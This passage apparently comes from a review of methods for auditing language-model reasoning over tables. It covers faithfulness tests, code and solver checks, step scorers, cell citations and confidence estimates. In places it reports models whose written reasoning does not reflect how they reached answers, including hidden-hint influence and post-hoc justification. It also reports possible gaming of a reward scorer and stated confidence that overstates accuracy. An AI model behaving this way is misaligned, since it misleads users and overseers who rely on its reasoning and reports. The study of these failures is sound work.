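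Taken literally, the definition also counts a model as failing if it points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, because the inserted argument has changed nothing. When the only choices are true and false, a model generally has to adopt the wrong conclusion at some point to count as faithful. Qwen3-32B's score of 89.8% therefore also means that bad arguments usually swayed it, and some of gpt-oss-20b's failures may be cases where it sensibly resisted them.

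The low scores aren't all due to this quirk. Inconsistency after the insertion was the main cause of failure across the seven subjects, and lack of influence came second. The gpt-oss models often dropped the inserted argument without explanation as soon as their own text began. But responses without an inserted argument were seldom inconsistent, so the overall result doesn't show that half of ordinary responses misreport their reasoning.

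The kind of training also seems to matter. When developers added reinforcement learning to models already trained on worked examples, the overall score fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards the right format and final answer, so it does little to keep a model's reasoning consistent with its answer.

### Whether faithful reasoning goes with correct answers

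If unfaithful reasoning usually led to wrong answers, grading the answers would catch most of it. However, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found no consistent link between the two. They measured how much each step of a response depends on earlier text that doesn't justify it. (This Liu did not write the unified definition of hallucination.)

In the revenue example, the step "the East grew by 30%" needs only the earlier steps that quote 50 and 65. A language model first identifies the supporting steps for every later step and for the answer. The researchers then compare the tested model's predictions when it can see different parts of its own earlier text. Let *D*₁ be how much the predictions change when the model sees all the earlier steps and not only the supporting ones, and *D*₂ how much they change when it sees the supporting steps and not just the question.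 Then

unfaithfulness = *D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂)

If *D*₁ is 1 and *D*₂ is 4, a fifth of the dependence lies outside the stated support.

To test the measure, the researchers gave a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters its own earlier answer, said that an expert considered it correct, and told it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and also rose on the other two datasets. The measure therefore responds to a hidden hint, although the change is small.

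The unfaithfulness measure did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For the same model, the published differences correspond to AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.63 for detecting wrong answers, where 0.5 is guessing. Over the whole response, unfaithfulness was somewhat higher for wrong answers in mathematics but lower for wrong answers to questions that combine facts from several texts. Four smaller models showed no consistent link either. None of the questions used tables, but there is no obvious reason to expect a strong link for table questions, because they offer many chances to be right by luck.

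Similarly, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for differences between models and subjects. The margin of error runs from −0.14 to 0.31, so a modest link remains possible.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict both results. Two experts labelled 1,183 responses that four models gave to questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions.

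| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Shen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning behind nearly a quarter of correct answers, and emphasise that correctness and faithfulness diverge. But the two are substantially linked, since unfaithful reasoning was more than twice as common among wrong answers as among correct ones.

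The difference probably arises because the experts had only the text. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided explanations. Those are also signs of poor reasoning, which leads to wrong answers more often whether or not the text accurately records the model's process. The labels therefore probably mix process faithfulness with the quality of the argument.

Shen and colleagues try to distinguish mistaken reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A response can contain a mistake and still be an accurate account of how the model went wrong. They found that in 14 of 16 comparisons, a judge model that looked for errors step by step was worse at detecting unfaithful responses than one that assessed the reasoning as a whole.

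### Checking facts with code and inferences with logic

Checking whether the table supports a response is easier than checking process faithfulness, because the response can be compared with the table. *TrustTable* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) checks facts and inferences separately, since a response can state false facts or draw conclusions that its facts don't justify. To check the facts, a language model turns the response's statements into pandas code, which is then run on the table. To check the inferences, a language model writes a formal solver, a program that tests whether the conclusions follow from the facts.

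Take the response that misread the North's revenue. Code to check it could look like this:

```
t = df[df["Region"] != "Total"].set_index("Region")
t.loc["North", "2025"] == 128      # False: the cell is 138
growth = (t["2025"] - t["2024"]) / t["2024"]
growth.idxmax() == "East"          # True
```

Grading the final answer amounts to running only the last line. The second line finds the misread cell.

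A response can also pass every check of this kind on its facts and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Suppose it reads, "The North grew by 15% and the South shrank by 5%, so the North grew fastest." Both growth rates are right, but the response left out the East. A solver searches for a case in which the stated facts are true and the conclusion is false, such as the East growing by 20%. It can find this case only if its program includes the fact that there is a third region.

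*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It translates each step into Prolog, a programming language for logic. A solver then checks whether the new claim could be false while everything established so far is true. If so, it returns a counterexample; otherwise, the step follows. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) similarly translates each step into formal logic and identifies the premises it rests on.

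The results of the checks then guide repeated repairs. Zhao and colleagues' loop finds and corrects faults without human labels, unlike the first critic for table-value errors, which needed the correct answer. In Cui and colleagues' loop, the model receives the failing step and the evidence against it. If the fault is local, the model edits that step; otherwise, it rewrites everything from the earliest failing step onwards. This continues for up to four rounds. In the example, the message that the East might have grown by 20% would lead the model to look up the missing row in the table, which makes it more useful than a message that the answer is wrong.

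Zhao and colleagues also built a test set, TrustTable-Bench, with errors that range from miscalculations to what they call schema misalignments. The 23.1% growth rate is a miscalculation, and using a column of forecasts as if it held actual revenue would presumably be a schema misalignment. They report in their abstract that the audit detects faulty reasoning more accurately than advanced alternatives. They also report that it outperforms judge models when used to give logically sound responses more weight in a majority vote over several sampled responses, or to reject responses whose steps fail the audit.

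Cui and colleagues' results make the claim about judge models more plausible. On 240 hand-checked responses, SymDiag reached an F1 of 70.7%, higher than the scores of judge models, reward models or a comparison of final answers. Removing the logical test of each step lowered the score more than removing any other part. However, the label "unfaithful" in this set covers every response with a wrong answer, so part of the task was to find wrong answers. At this F1, the system also still missed or wrongly flagged many responses.

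### Scoring the steps

Another way to check reasoning is to train a process reward model, which scores each step. A system can then sample several responses, combine the step scores for each into a single score, and choose the response that scores highest. *TaTToo* (2025) describes a process reward model that uses tools to score reasoning about tables. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (Tang, Zhou and Mesgar, 2025) compares several designs.

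Their best design, GenPRM, first examines a step in words, then writes and runs Python code to check it. The researchers trained it on WikiTableQuestions and TabFact, a collection of true-or-false claims about tables. They tested it on those two datasets, the harder questions of CRT, and SciTab. For the test, they labelled 1,916 steps from 300 responses by hand. The table shows the percentage of steps each scorer classified correctly. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

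| Scorer | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact | CRT | SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model, 32B | 90.3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| GenPRM 7B, words only | 81.0 | 80.3 | 71.6 | 75.0 |
| GenPRM 7B, words and code | 91.4 | 90.1 | 77.6 | 84.9 |
| GenPRM 32B, words only | 84.8 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 80.9 |
| GenPRM 32B, words and code | 93.7 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 85.7 |

Code helped on every collection and at both sizes. The scores look less impressive given that 71% of all the steps were correct, so a scorer could have been right that often by approving every step.

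Better step scores didn't reliably select better answers. The 7B version of GenPRM roughly matched the 32B judge at classifying steps, but was worse at choosing among responses. Majority voting beat GenPRM by 3 points on CRT and 2 points on SciTab. Tang and colleagues found that responses with higher average scores weren't necessarily correct more often.

The researchers attribute the problem to averaging the step scores, which can rank a wrong answer above a right one. For example, a response that quotes five cells correctly and then divides by the wrong one would score 5/6, or 0.83, despite its wrong answer. Another that misreads the North's revenue but gets its other two steps right would score only 0.67, even if its answer is right. When the researchers gave more weight to the last steps, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 4.6 points across the four collections.

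An auditor who cares about the reasoning itself would want the response with the misread cell to score low. GenPRM's training data may even make it too lenient with such errors. Each step had two labels, one based on an estimate of whether the step changed the chance of reaching the right answer, and the other on a language model's reading of the step. The researchers discarded examples where the two labels disagreed. The labels would often disagree on a misreading that didn't harm the answer, so the training data probably contained few of these.

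### What an audit can prove

An audit can check whether the table supports every step of a response and whether the conclusion follows. If the response passes, and the checks are right and are based on the question the user meant to ask, the answer is correct however the model found it. Similarly, a proof is valid even if the mathematician guessed the theorem first. A user who needs only one growth rate therefore needs no further checks.

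The audit can't show process faithfulness because it covers only the question, the table and the written steps. A model that calculated the growth rates and a model that took the user's hint could write the same steps, and an audit would have to give both the same verdict. The difference matters because a model that follows hints may look sound on every table where the hints are right, then pick the wrong region when they aren't.

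A repair loop can make the written reasoning better supported by the table but less faithful to how the model reached its answer. This happens when the model rewrites a failed step but keeps the answer it had already reached. Shen and colleagues would call the new step post-hoc reasoning, one of their two main kinds of unfaithfulness. Deriving the answer again from the repaired steps would avoid some of this, but the old answer stays in the model's context unless someone removes it.

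Finding out how a model reached its answer requires an experiment, such as changing the hint, a cell or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Even then the evidence is indirect because, as Shen and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the model's true reasoning and compare it with the text. In their results, adding a mistake to the reasoning works best as a test in mathematics, where each step depends on the one before. In questions about facts, the answer often doesn't depend on the altered step. The same is true of many table questions. For example, misreading the South's revenue rarely affects the calculation for the East.

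### Mistakes made by the auditor

An audit also depends on code and translations that a language model writes, and these can be wrong. In *RePanda*, Malemir Chegini, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to turn claims about tables into pandas queries. The queries returned the right verdict for 84.1% of the claims in TabFact. The share of correct queries may be lower, because a claim is either true or false, and a faulty query can return the right verdict by luck, just as a faulty chain of thought can. Stronger models should write better queries, but any faulty ones can still return the right verdict.

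Tang and colleagues looked at 60 steps where running code had changed GenPRM's verdict. The code was right in 43 cases and wrong in 17. It helped most with counting, adding and looking up cells. Some of its errors came from row numbers, because the model counted the header as a row only some of the time. An auditor with this fault would read the South's revenue instead of the North's and report an error in a correct step.

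A step scorer's small error rate adds up over a whole response. The responses that Tang and colleagues labelled had 6.4 steps on average, and the best scorer on WikiTableQuestions classified 93.7% of steps correctly. If its errors are independent and equally common on correct and incorrect steps, it will wrongly flag at least one step in about a third of flawless responses of that length. In a repair loop, each false alarm can lead the model to change a correct step.

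Cui and colleagues try to separate faults in the reasoning from faults in the translation. SymDiag translates each response in two ways, compares the results, and checks whether an apparent contradiction disappears after a harmless rewording. Before this auditing, 20.1% of attempts failed because of translation errors, and after three rounds of feedback almost none did. But most of these were Prolog syntax errors, which a computer detects automatically. Code that runs but expresses the wrong thing, such as a query that uses the wrong column, is harder to find.

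Comparing two translations won't always catch a misreading. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, warns that two independent translations can agree because they share the same mistake. If both take "grew fastest" to mean "added the most dollars", the North, which added $18 million, will pass the check, and a correct response that names the East will fail.

*HyperLogic* therefore adds checks on concrete cases. One looks for situations that a translation allows but the original text forbids, which points to a missing rule. Another removes one rule at a time. If this allows a new situation that the original text also permits, the rule was too strict. A human expert then reviews the evidence, including translations that agree with each other. A user can run a similar test for a question about a table, using a tiny table on which the two meanings give different answers. If one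 region grows from 100 to 120 and another from 10 to 15, an auditor that approves the first as the "fastest" is measuring growth in dollars rather than as a percentage.

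## Citations to table cells

Written reasoning is quicker to audit if every step cites the cells it relies on. A cell citation is usually a row number and a column number. If both numbers start at 0 and the header row doesn't count, [2, 2] in the revenue table is the cell with 65, the East's revenue in 2025.

Suppose a model writes "The East's revenue was $65 million in 2025" and cites [1, 2]. That cell exists, but it contains 76, the South's revenue, so it doesn't support the claim. A citation of [7, 2] would be worse, because the table has only four rows of data and the cell doesn't exist. A program can check that a cell exists by comparing its position with the size of the table. Checking that the cell supports the claim is harder, because it requires reading the cell with its headers and comparing it with the claim.

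A cited cell can exist and support the claim even if the model didn't use it to produce the answer. Readers can't tell from the citation alone whether the model used the cell, which is a question of process faithfulness.

### Citations added to finished answers

Early systems for checking claims against tables, such as the true-or-false claims in TabFact (2019), didn't cite cells. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) point out in *RSAT* that systems for this task give a verdict without showing which cells it rests on.

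*MATSA* (Mathur, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes a finished answer and finds the table rows and columns that support it. The system splits the answer into single facts, writes a description of every row and column, and picks out the descriptions that resemble each fact. GPT-4o then narrows the selection to those the answer needs. The paper also introduces TabCite, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia tables and airlines' annual reports. On 100 samples from each of the benchmark's three parts, the system's F1 was 0.78 to 0.88 for rows and 0.61 to 0.91 for columns.

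In the paper's opening example, an answer has citations but is still wrong. It gives a company's revenue as 201,351 million in 2017 and 199,014 million in 2016, with a citation for each, but states the total as 409,365 million instead of 400,365 million. It also adds the two years' revenue per mile, 11.99 and 11.55 cents, to get 23.54 cents, although the combined figure must lie between the two.

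TabCite's labels are also unreliable. Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TraceBack*, inspected 500 examples from each of TabCite's two Wikipedia sources and found error rates of 21.7% and 55.3%. In one example, the labels for a question about an actress's role included an unrelated film from the same year. The researchers built CiteBench by labelling about 1,500 examples by hand, linking each phrase of an answer to individual cells.

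The TraceBack system picks the relevant columns, filters the rows, splits the question into smaller ones and finds the cells for each. This lets it cite cells that the answer relies on but doesn't mention, such as the North's and South's revenues when the answer is "the East grew fastest". With GPT-4o, 74.2% of the cells it cited were correct on one Wikipedia set and 89.8% on the other, and it found 67.1% and 78.8% of the cells it should have cited. On the airline reports, it found 95.2% of the cells it should have cited, but only 52.4% of the cells it cited were correct.

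### Training a model to cite as it reasons

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy instead train small models to write citations as part of their reasoning. Their method, RSAT, produces output in JSON. For the revenue question, it could look like this:

```
{"reasoning_steps": [
  {"step": "The East's revenue rose from 50 to 65.",
   "cited_cells": [[2,1], [2,2]]},
  {"step": "It grew by 30%, more than the North or South.",
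   "cited_cells": [[0,1], [0,2], [1,1], [1,2], [2,1], [2,2]]}],
 "answer": "East, 30%"}
```

The models first learn this format by imitation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 1,000 examples, 900 for training and 100 for validation. A program checked that each example was valid JSON, had three or four steps, and cited only cells within the table, but not whether the cells supported the steps.

Reinforcement learning on 500 questions follows. The model writes eight responses to each question, and each response earns a reward:

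reward = answer + 0.3 × validity + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × parsimony + format

- The answer score is the F1 of the words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer.
- Validity is the share of cited cells that exist.
- Support comes from an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text supports another. It compares the values of the cited cells with the text of the step. The score is the average over all steps, and a step without citations gets 0.
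- Parsimony discourages citing half the table. A step gets 1 if it cites up to three cells, loses 0.2 for each further cell, and gets 0 from eight cells upwards. This score is also an average over the steps.
- The format score is −1 if the output isn't valid JSON, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the entailment model gives the first step above 0.9 and the second, which involves arithmetic, 0.3. The response then scores:

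```
Answer:     matches the reference                 1.00
Validity:   8 of 8 citations valid    0.3 x 1.0 = 0.30
Support:    (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6     0.5 x 0.6 = 0.30
Parsimony:  (1.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7     0.2 x 0.7 = 0.14
Format:     valid JSON                            0.00
Total                                             1.74
```

The maximum reward is 2, but training depends on how a response compares with the others for the same question. If the eight rewards average 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, this response is 1.2 standard deviations above average, so training makes similar responses more likely.

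Deleting the second step would raise the reward to 1 + 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.95, although the response would no longer compare the East with any other region. No part of the reward measures whether the steps are enough to establish the answer. Some of the trained models ended up writing a single step per response, and Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge that this may be over-compression. Parsimony also penalises responses to questions that need many rows, since a step that adds up eight cells gets a parsimony score of 0 even if all eight are necessary.

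### Higher support scores

The researchers tested six models on 500 items from WikiTableQuestions, TabFact and FeTaQA, whose answers are full sentences. They call the support score "faithfulness", but it measures only whether the cited cells support the text. The table compares models trained by imitation alone with models also trained with reinforcement learning (RL). The last column is for untrained models that answered first and added citations in a second pass.

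| Model | Support, imitation | Support, with RL | Answer F1, imitation | Answer F1, with RL | Valid output when citing afterwards, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.149 | 0.847 | 0.371 | 0.524 | 24.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.213 | 0.946 | 0.531 | 0.592 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.977 | 0.576 | 0.619 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.192 | 0.480 | 0.403 | 0.537 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.269 | 0.735 | 0.546 | 0.592 | 9.0 |
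| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.972 | 0.555 | 0.647 | 4.0 |
| Average | 0.224 | 0.826 | 0.497 | 0.585 | 11.9 |

Citation validity averaged 0.986 after imitation and rose only to 0.992 after reinforcement learning, so the models had learned to cite real cells before those cells supported what they wrote. In one example about the dates of a concert tour, Qwen 7B cited 15 cells in a single step after imitation alone, but only one date cell per step after reinforcement learning.

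### Weaknesses of the support score

The entailment model apparently receives only the values of the cited cells, without their headers. For the step about the East, its evidence would be "50 65", which doesn't mention the East, revenue or either year. If a model wrote "The East's revenue was 50 in 2025" and cited the 2024 cell, the evidence would be "50", which doesn't show that the year is wrong. The score can therefore miss a value from the wrong column, an error that Yang and colleagues count as an incorrect citation. The RSAT paper's own sample step, "Team A had 15 wins", cites two cells from the wins column and none with the team's name.

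Anvekar and colleagues handle this better in FairScore, their automatic measure of citation quality. FairScore turns each cited cell into a short sentence with its column header and, if necessary, its row label, then compares the sentence with the facts in the answer. The researchers' own hand-made citations should score close to 100%, but FairScore gave them 83.2% precision and 88.3% recall.

RSAT's evaluation is also circular, because the same entailment model provides the reward in training and the score in testing. The trained models may have learned to write whatever this scorer rates highly. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge the problem but offer two replies.

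They first point out that when they removed support from the reward, the support score fell to 0.117 for Qwen 7B and 0.031 for Llama 8B, while the other measures stayed largely intact. They argue that a model merely gaming the score would not depend so heavily on the reward. But gaming the score also depends on the reward, so the score would collapse in either case.

Their other reply is that answers improved along with support, by 0.09 in F1 on average, but answers improved about as much without the support reward. Qwen 7B's F1 rose from 0.576 after imitation to 0.619 with the full reward and 0.635 without the support reward. Llama 8B's rose from 0.555 to 0.647 with the full reward and 0.638 without the support reward. The gain therefore probably came from rewarding correct answers, and it is not evidence of better citations.

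The low scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers call the citations from models trained without the support reward "essentially random", but these models scored well below the 0.22 or so that the researchers suggest random citations would score. The models may have learned from the parsimony reward to cite very few cells, so that even a correct citation gave the entailment model only a bare number.

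Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call for human evaluation of 50 to 100 examples, which they haven't done. Another easy test would be to run their entailment model on the hand-made citations in CiteBench. If correct citations by people scored far below 0.97, that would suggest the trained models' scores reflect the scorer more than good citation. It is also unclear whether the results extend to models above 8 billion parameters, or to financial and medical tables, since the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions.

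### Whether citations must come during the reasoning

The RSAT paper concludes that a model has to cite while it reasons, because citing afterwards mostly failed. These were mainly format errors. Between 76% and nearly 100% of the second-pass outputs were empty or contained no JSON, so they are weak evidence of whether the models could find the right cells. The comparison was also uneven, because the models that cited afterwards had not been trained in the format. Untrained models that cited while reasoning produced valid output only 38% of the time, compared with 99% after imitation training.

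TraceBack suggests, however, that a small model can cite cells for a finished answer if the task is split into small pieces. One version used Qwen2.5-7B, the same model that produced valid output only 14% of the time in the RSAT test. About 74% to 75% of the cells this version cited were correct on all three CiteBench sets. It found 81% of the correct cells on the airline reports, but only 40% and 42% on the Wikipedia sets.

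### Finding the cells when the answer is known

*VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested citation separately from answering. Models were given a table, a question and the correct answer, and were asked only for the cells that supported it. The 200 tables came as Markdown, JSON or images with varied fonts and header colours, and their cells had spreadsheet-style labels such as B3.

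These are average percentages for four models with 4 billion parameters, each tested with three kinds of prompt. The first column of figures comes from a separate test in which the models had to answer the questions themselves.

| Format | Correct answers | Correct cells | Correct rows | Correct columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 55.1 | 25.6 | 71.6 | 30.0 |
| JSON | 55.2 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 26.2 |
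| Image | 48.7 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 44.2 |

The models answered over half of the text questions correctly but found the right cells much less often, even when they were given the answer. In Markdown and images, columns were harder to identify than rows. Larger models did better. Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, reasoning step by step, found the right cells 59.0% of the time in Markdown and 70.1% in images.

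Accuracy with JSON stayed at about 1.5% or lower for models of every size. A model that finds most of the evidence in Markdown can probably recognise it in JSON too, so the difficulty may lie in converting a place in nested text into a label like B3. Citing cells by name, as in "East, 2025", would avoid this conversion if the table's labels are unique.

### Highlighting the cells that a query used

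A program can record which cells it used, so nobody has to rely on the model's own citations. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) introduces Plan-of-SQLs, a system that works this way. A language model splits the question into simple steps in plain language and turns each into an SQL query with at most one condition. After each query runs, the system highlights the selected rows and columns in yellow and the cells that met the condition in green.

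The highlighted cells produced the answer, except when a query failed and the language model answered directly, which happened for 3.2% of TabFact claims and 13.6% of WikiTableQuestions questions. A query can still use the wrong column, but the highlights show which column it used, even to someone who can't read SQL.

### Whether citations help people catch errors

People tend to like citations. Sixteen participants in the study by Mathur and colleagues chose "extremely useful" in 67% of their ratings of MATSA's highlights as an aid to checking answers. But the study didn't measure whether they caught more wrong answers. The Plan-of-SQLs researchers had 32 computer science students predict the system's answer from its explanation. The students were right 93.0% of the time, compared with 83.7% to 86.5% for explanations from three other systems. The researchers used judge models, rather than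 the students, to test the separate skill of noticing that an answer is wrong.

*Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) comes closer to testing whether people can catch errors in tables. For each question, crowd workers saw seven candidate queries, each with a plain-English description and highlighted cells, and had to pick the correct one or "none". The 35 workers succeeded 78.4% of the time. The descriptions probably mattered a lot, because different queries can highlight the same cells. For example, "more than 4" and "at least 5 and less than 17" select the same rows if no value is above 16.

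*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a study of arithmetic and reading questions, found that highlights can make errors harder to catch. Models marked the facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. 63 students then judged whether answers were right, with up to two minutes for each. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same responses without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
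|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer, seconds | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Right answers recognised, % | 84.5 | 78.8 |
| Wrong answers recognised, % | 54.8 | 72.2 |

The overall effect depends on how often the model is wrong. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, readers with highlights would miss between four and five of them and wrongly reject 14 correct answers, while readers without highlights would miss about three and wrongly reject 19. Highlights therefore increase the total number of correct judgements as long as fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. For a company's accounts, though, one more missed error may be worse than five unnecessary checks.

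Detailed evidence can also make people more cautious without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that links claims in an answer to evidence in scientific papers and marks unsupported and omitted claims. The 26 researchers who used it trusted the model less than they did with ordinary source citations, but they didn't edit its text significantly more. The paper attributes this partly to the time and effort of checking.

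The benefit is clearer when people do check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recorded 30 instances in which participants checked the sources behind ChatGPT's answers. In 7 of these, they answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong, and in 4 they still agreed with its wrong answer. The participants who checked may have been more suspicious to begin with, so their correct answers may not be due entirely to the sources.

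Highlighting the cited cells in a table could also help readers notice omissions. If a model answers "North, 15%" and cites only the cells for the North and South, every citation may be correct, but the East's row will have no highlight. Readers can notice this gap only if they see the whole table.

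## Confidence scores and agreement between repeated answers

Checking every cited cell and calculation takes time, so it helps to know which answers most need checking. A user can ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Neither requires knowing the correct answer or having access to the model's internal activity.

Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, compared five such methods on WikiTableQuestions and TableBench, using models from 2024 and 2025.

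### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch across groups of answers with similar confidence. It is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, with larger groups given more weight.

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten with 60% confidence, of which five are right. Then

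ECE = 10/20 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 10/20 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.15

A model can have a low ECE even if its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its scores can't be used to choose which answers to check. For this reason, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also reports AUROC. The model in this example has an AUROC of 0.5, because all its scores are tied and a tie counts as half.

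A model that is often wrong can be badly calibrated and still have an AUROC of 1. This happens if it states 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one. For choosing which answers to review, AUROC matters more than ECE.

### Five confidence scores

- **Stated confidence.** The model gives its answer and a score from 0 to 100 in the same response.
- **Asking afterwards.** The model answers first, and a second prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model gives. Researchers call this method P(True).
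- **Self-consistency.** The model answers five times, choosing its words partly at random. The score is the share of answers that match the most common one.
- **Semantic entropy.** This method uses the same five answers but takes into account how all of them are divided.
- **Format agreement.** The model answers once for each of four versions of the table, in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, with the randomness turned down to zero. The score is again the share that match the most common answer. This is Voss's own proposal.

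Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread over different groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the *N* answers in group *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, and the score is 1 − *H* / log₂ *N*

Suppose someone asks five times how much the East's revenue grew, and the model answers 30% three times, 23.1% once and 15% once.

```
Self-consistency:  3/5                        = 0.60
Entropy H:         0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464      = 1.37
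Entropy score:     1 - 1.37/2.32              = 0.41
```

If three of the four table formats lead to 30%, format agreement is 3/4, or 0.75.

If the five answers had split three to two, self-consistency would still be 0.60, but the entropy score would be 0.58. With only five answers, however, the entropy score never reverses the order in which self-consistency ranks two splits; it only breaks ties. The two methods should therefore perform almost equally, and they do in Voss's results.

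### Different formats, different answers

Format agreement makes use of the finding that a model's performance depends on the table's format, which had mostly been a nuisance. In *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks* (2023), performance on a column lookup test was 18.4 percentage points lower with Markdown than with HTML. Researchers also disagreed about which format was best. According to the survey *Large Language Models(LLMs) on Tabular Data* (2024), some favoured HTML or XML for GPT models and others favoured JSON.

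Voss treats disagreement between table formats as a warning. If a model reads the North's 2025 revenue as 138 when a table is in CSV but 120 when the same table is in HTML, at least one answer is wrong, and the model has probably mixed up the columns. Reordering the rows and columns could also reveal such errors, since *The Power of Order* (2026) found that this too changes models' answers.

Changing a table's format preserves all its information only if the table is simple, though Voss describes the change as lossless. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) point out in *LTEM* that CSV and Markdown can't express merged cells, such as a "Revenue" heading that spans the columns for 2024 and 2025. A model may give different answers for two formats of a table like this because one format leaves out information.

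Newer models may also be less sensitive to format. Kim and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and average accuracy was 80.8% with CSV, 81.0% with Markdown and 81.2% with HTML. It was noticeably lower only with LaTeX, a typesetting language, at 77.7%. The questions were fairly easy, because the researchers kept only those that two small models had answered correctly, but *MMTU* (2025) also found that the leading reasoning models were becoming less sensitive to format, except for HTML. Comparing answers across formats can't detect an error that a model repeats in every format.

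### Overconfidence on WikiTableQuestions

These are Voss's results on WikiTableQuestions. The last three columns are AUROCs.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Average stated confidence, % | Stated | Asked afterwards | Format agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 99.5 | 0.52 | – | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 98.5 | 0.54 | – | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 98.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6 | 95.5 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
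| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 88.9 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

Every model overstated its accuracy by 23 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but its stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors because nearly all its scores were above 95%. Format agreement was much better at finding errors for four of the five models. It also reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.23–0.30 to 0.09–0.17.

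Voss's headline calibration errors are higher, at 0.35 to 0.64, and come from a smoothed version of ECE. The 0.64 for GPT-4o mini seems impossible. The model's stated confidence averaged 95.5% and 34.4% of its answers were wrong, so its scores can't have differed from the outcomes by more than about 0.39 on average.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, as its stated confidence had the highest AUROC in the table, slightly above format agreement. Its confidence averaged 22 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 3 points for Llama. But asking Gemini afterwards whether it was right worked no better than guessing. A method that works for one model may therefore fail for another, or for the same model with different wording.

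### Results on TableBench

The models did much worse on the harder questions of TableBench. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Accuracy, % | Stated | Asked afterwards | Format agreement | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 0.72 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.0 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
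| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.85 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.7 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The methods that compare several answers did best for every model Voss tested them on. When asked about its answers afterwards, Gemini scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, so it tended to express more confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

In the abstract, Voss gives an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 for the three agreement methods, but this range applies only to TableBench. On WikiTableQuestions, format agreement reached 0.74 to 0.78. The two sampling methods reached 0.75, though Voss ran them on this dataset only with Llama.

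### Four calls instead of five

Voss concludes that format agreement matches the sampling methods with 20% fewer model calls (four instead of five). Voss doesn't report self-consistency with four samples, so the results don't show which method is better for the same number of calls.

Four calls, one in each format, can also cost more than five calls in a single format, because providers usually charge by the token and HTML is long. In *TQA-Bench* (2024), the same tables take about 3,700 tokens in CSV, 5,400 in Markdown, 5,800 in JSON and 10,500 in HTML. One call in each format therefore uses about 25,400 tokens of table, which is only 6% less than five calls in Markdown (27,000) and more than five calls in CSV (about 18,700).

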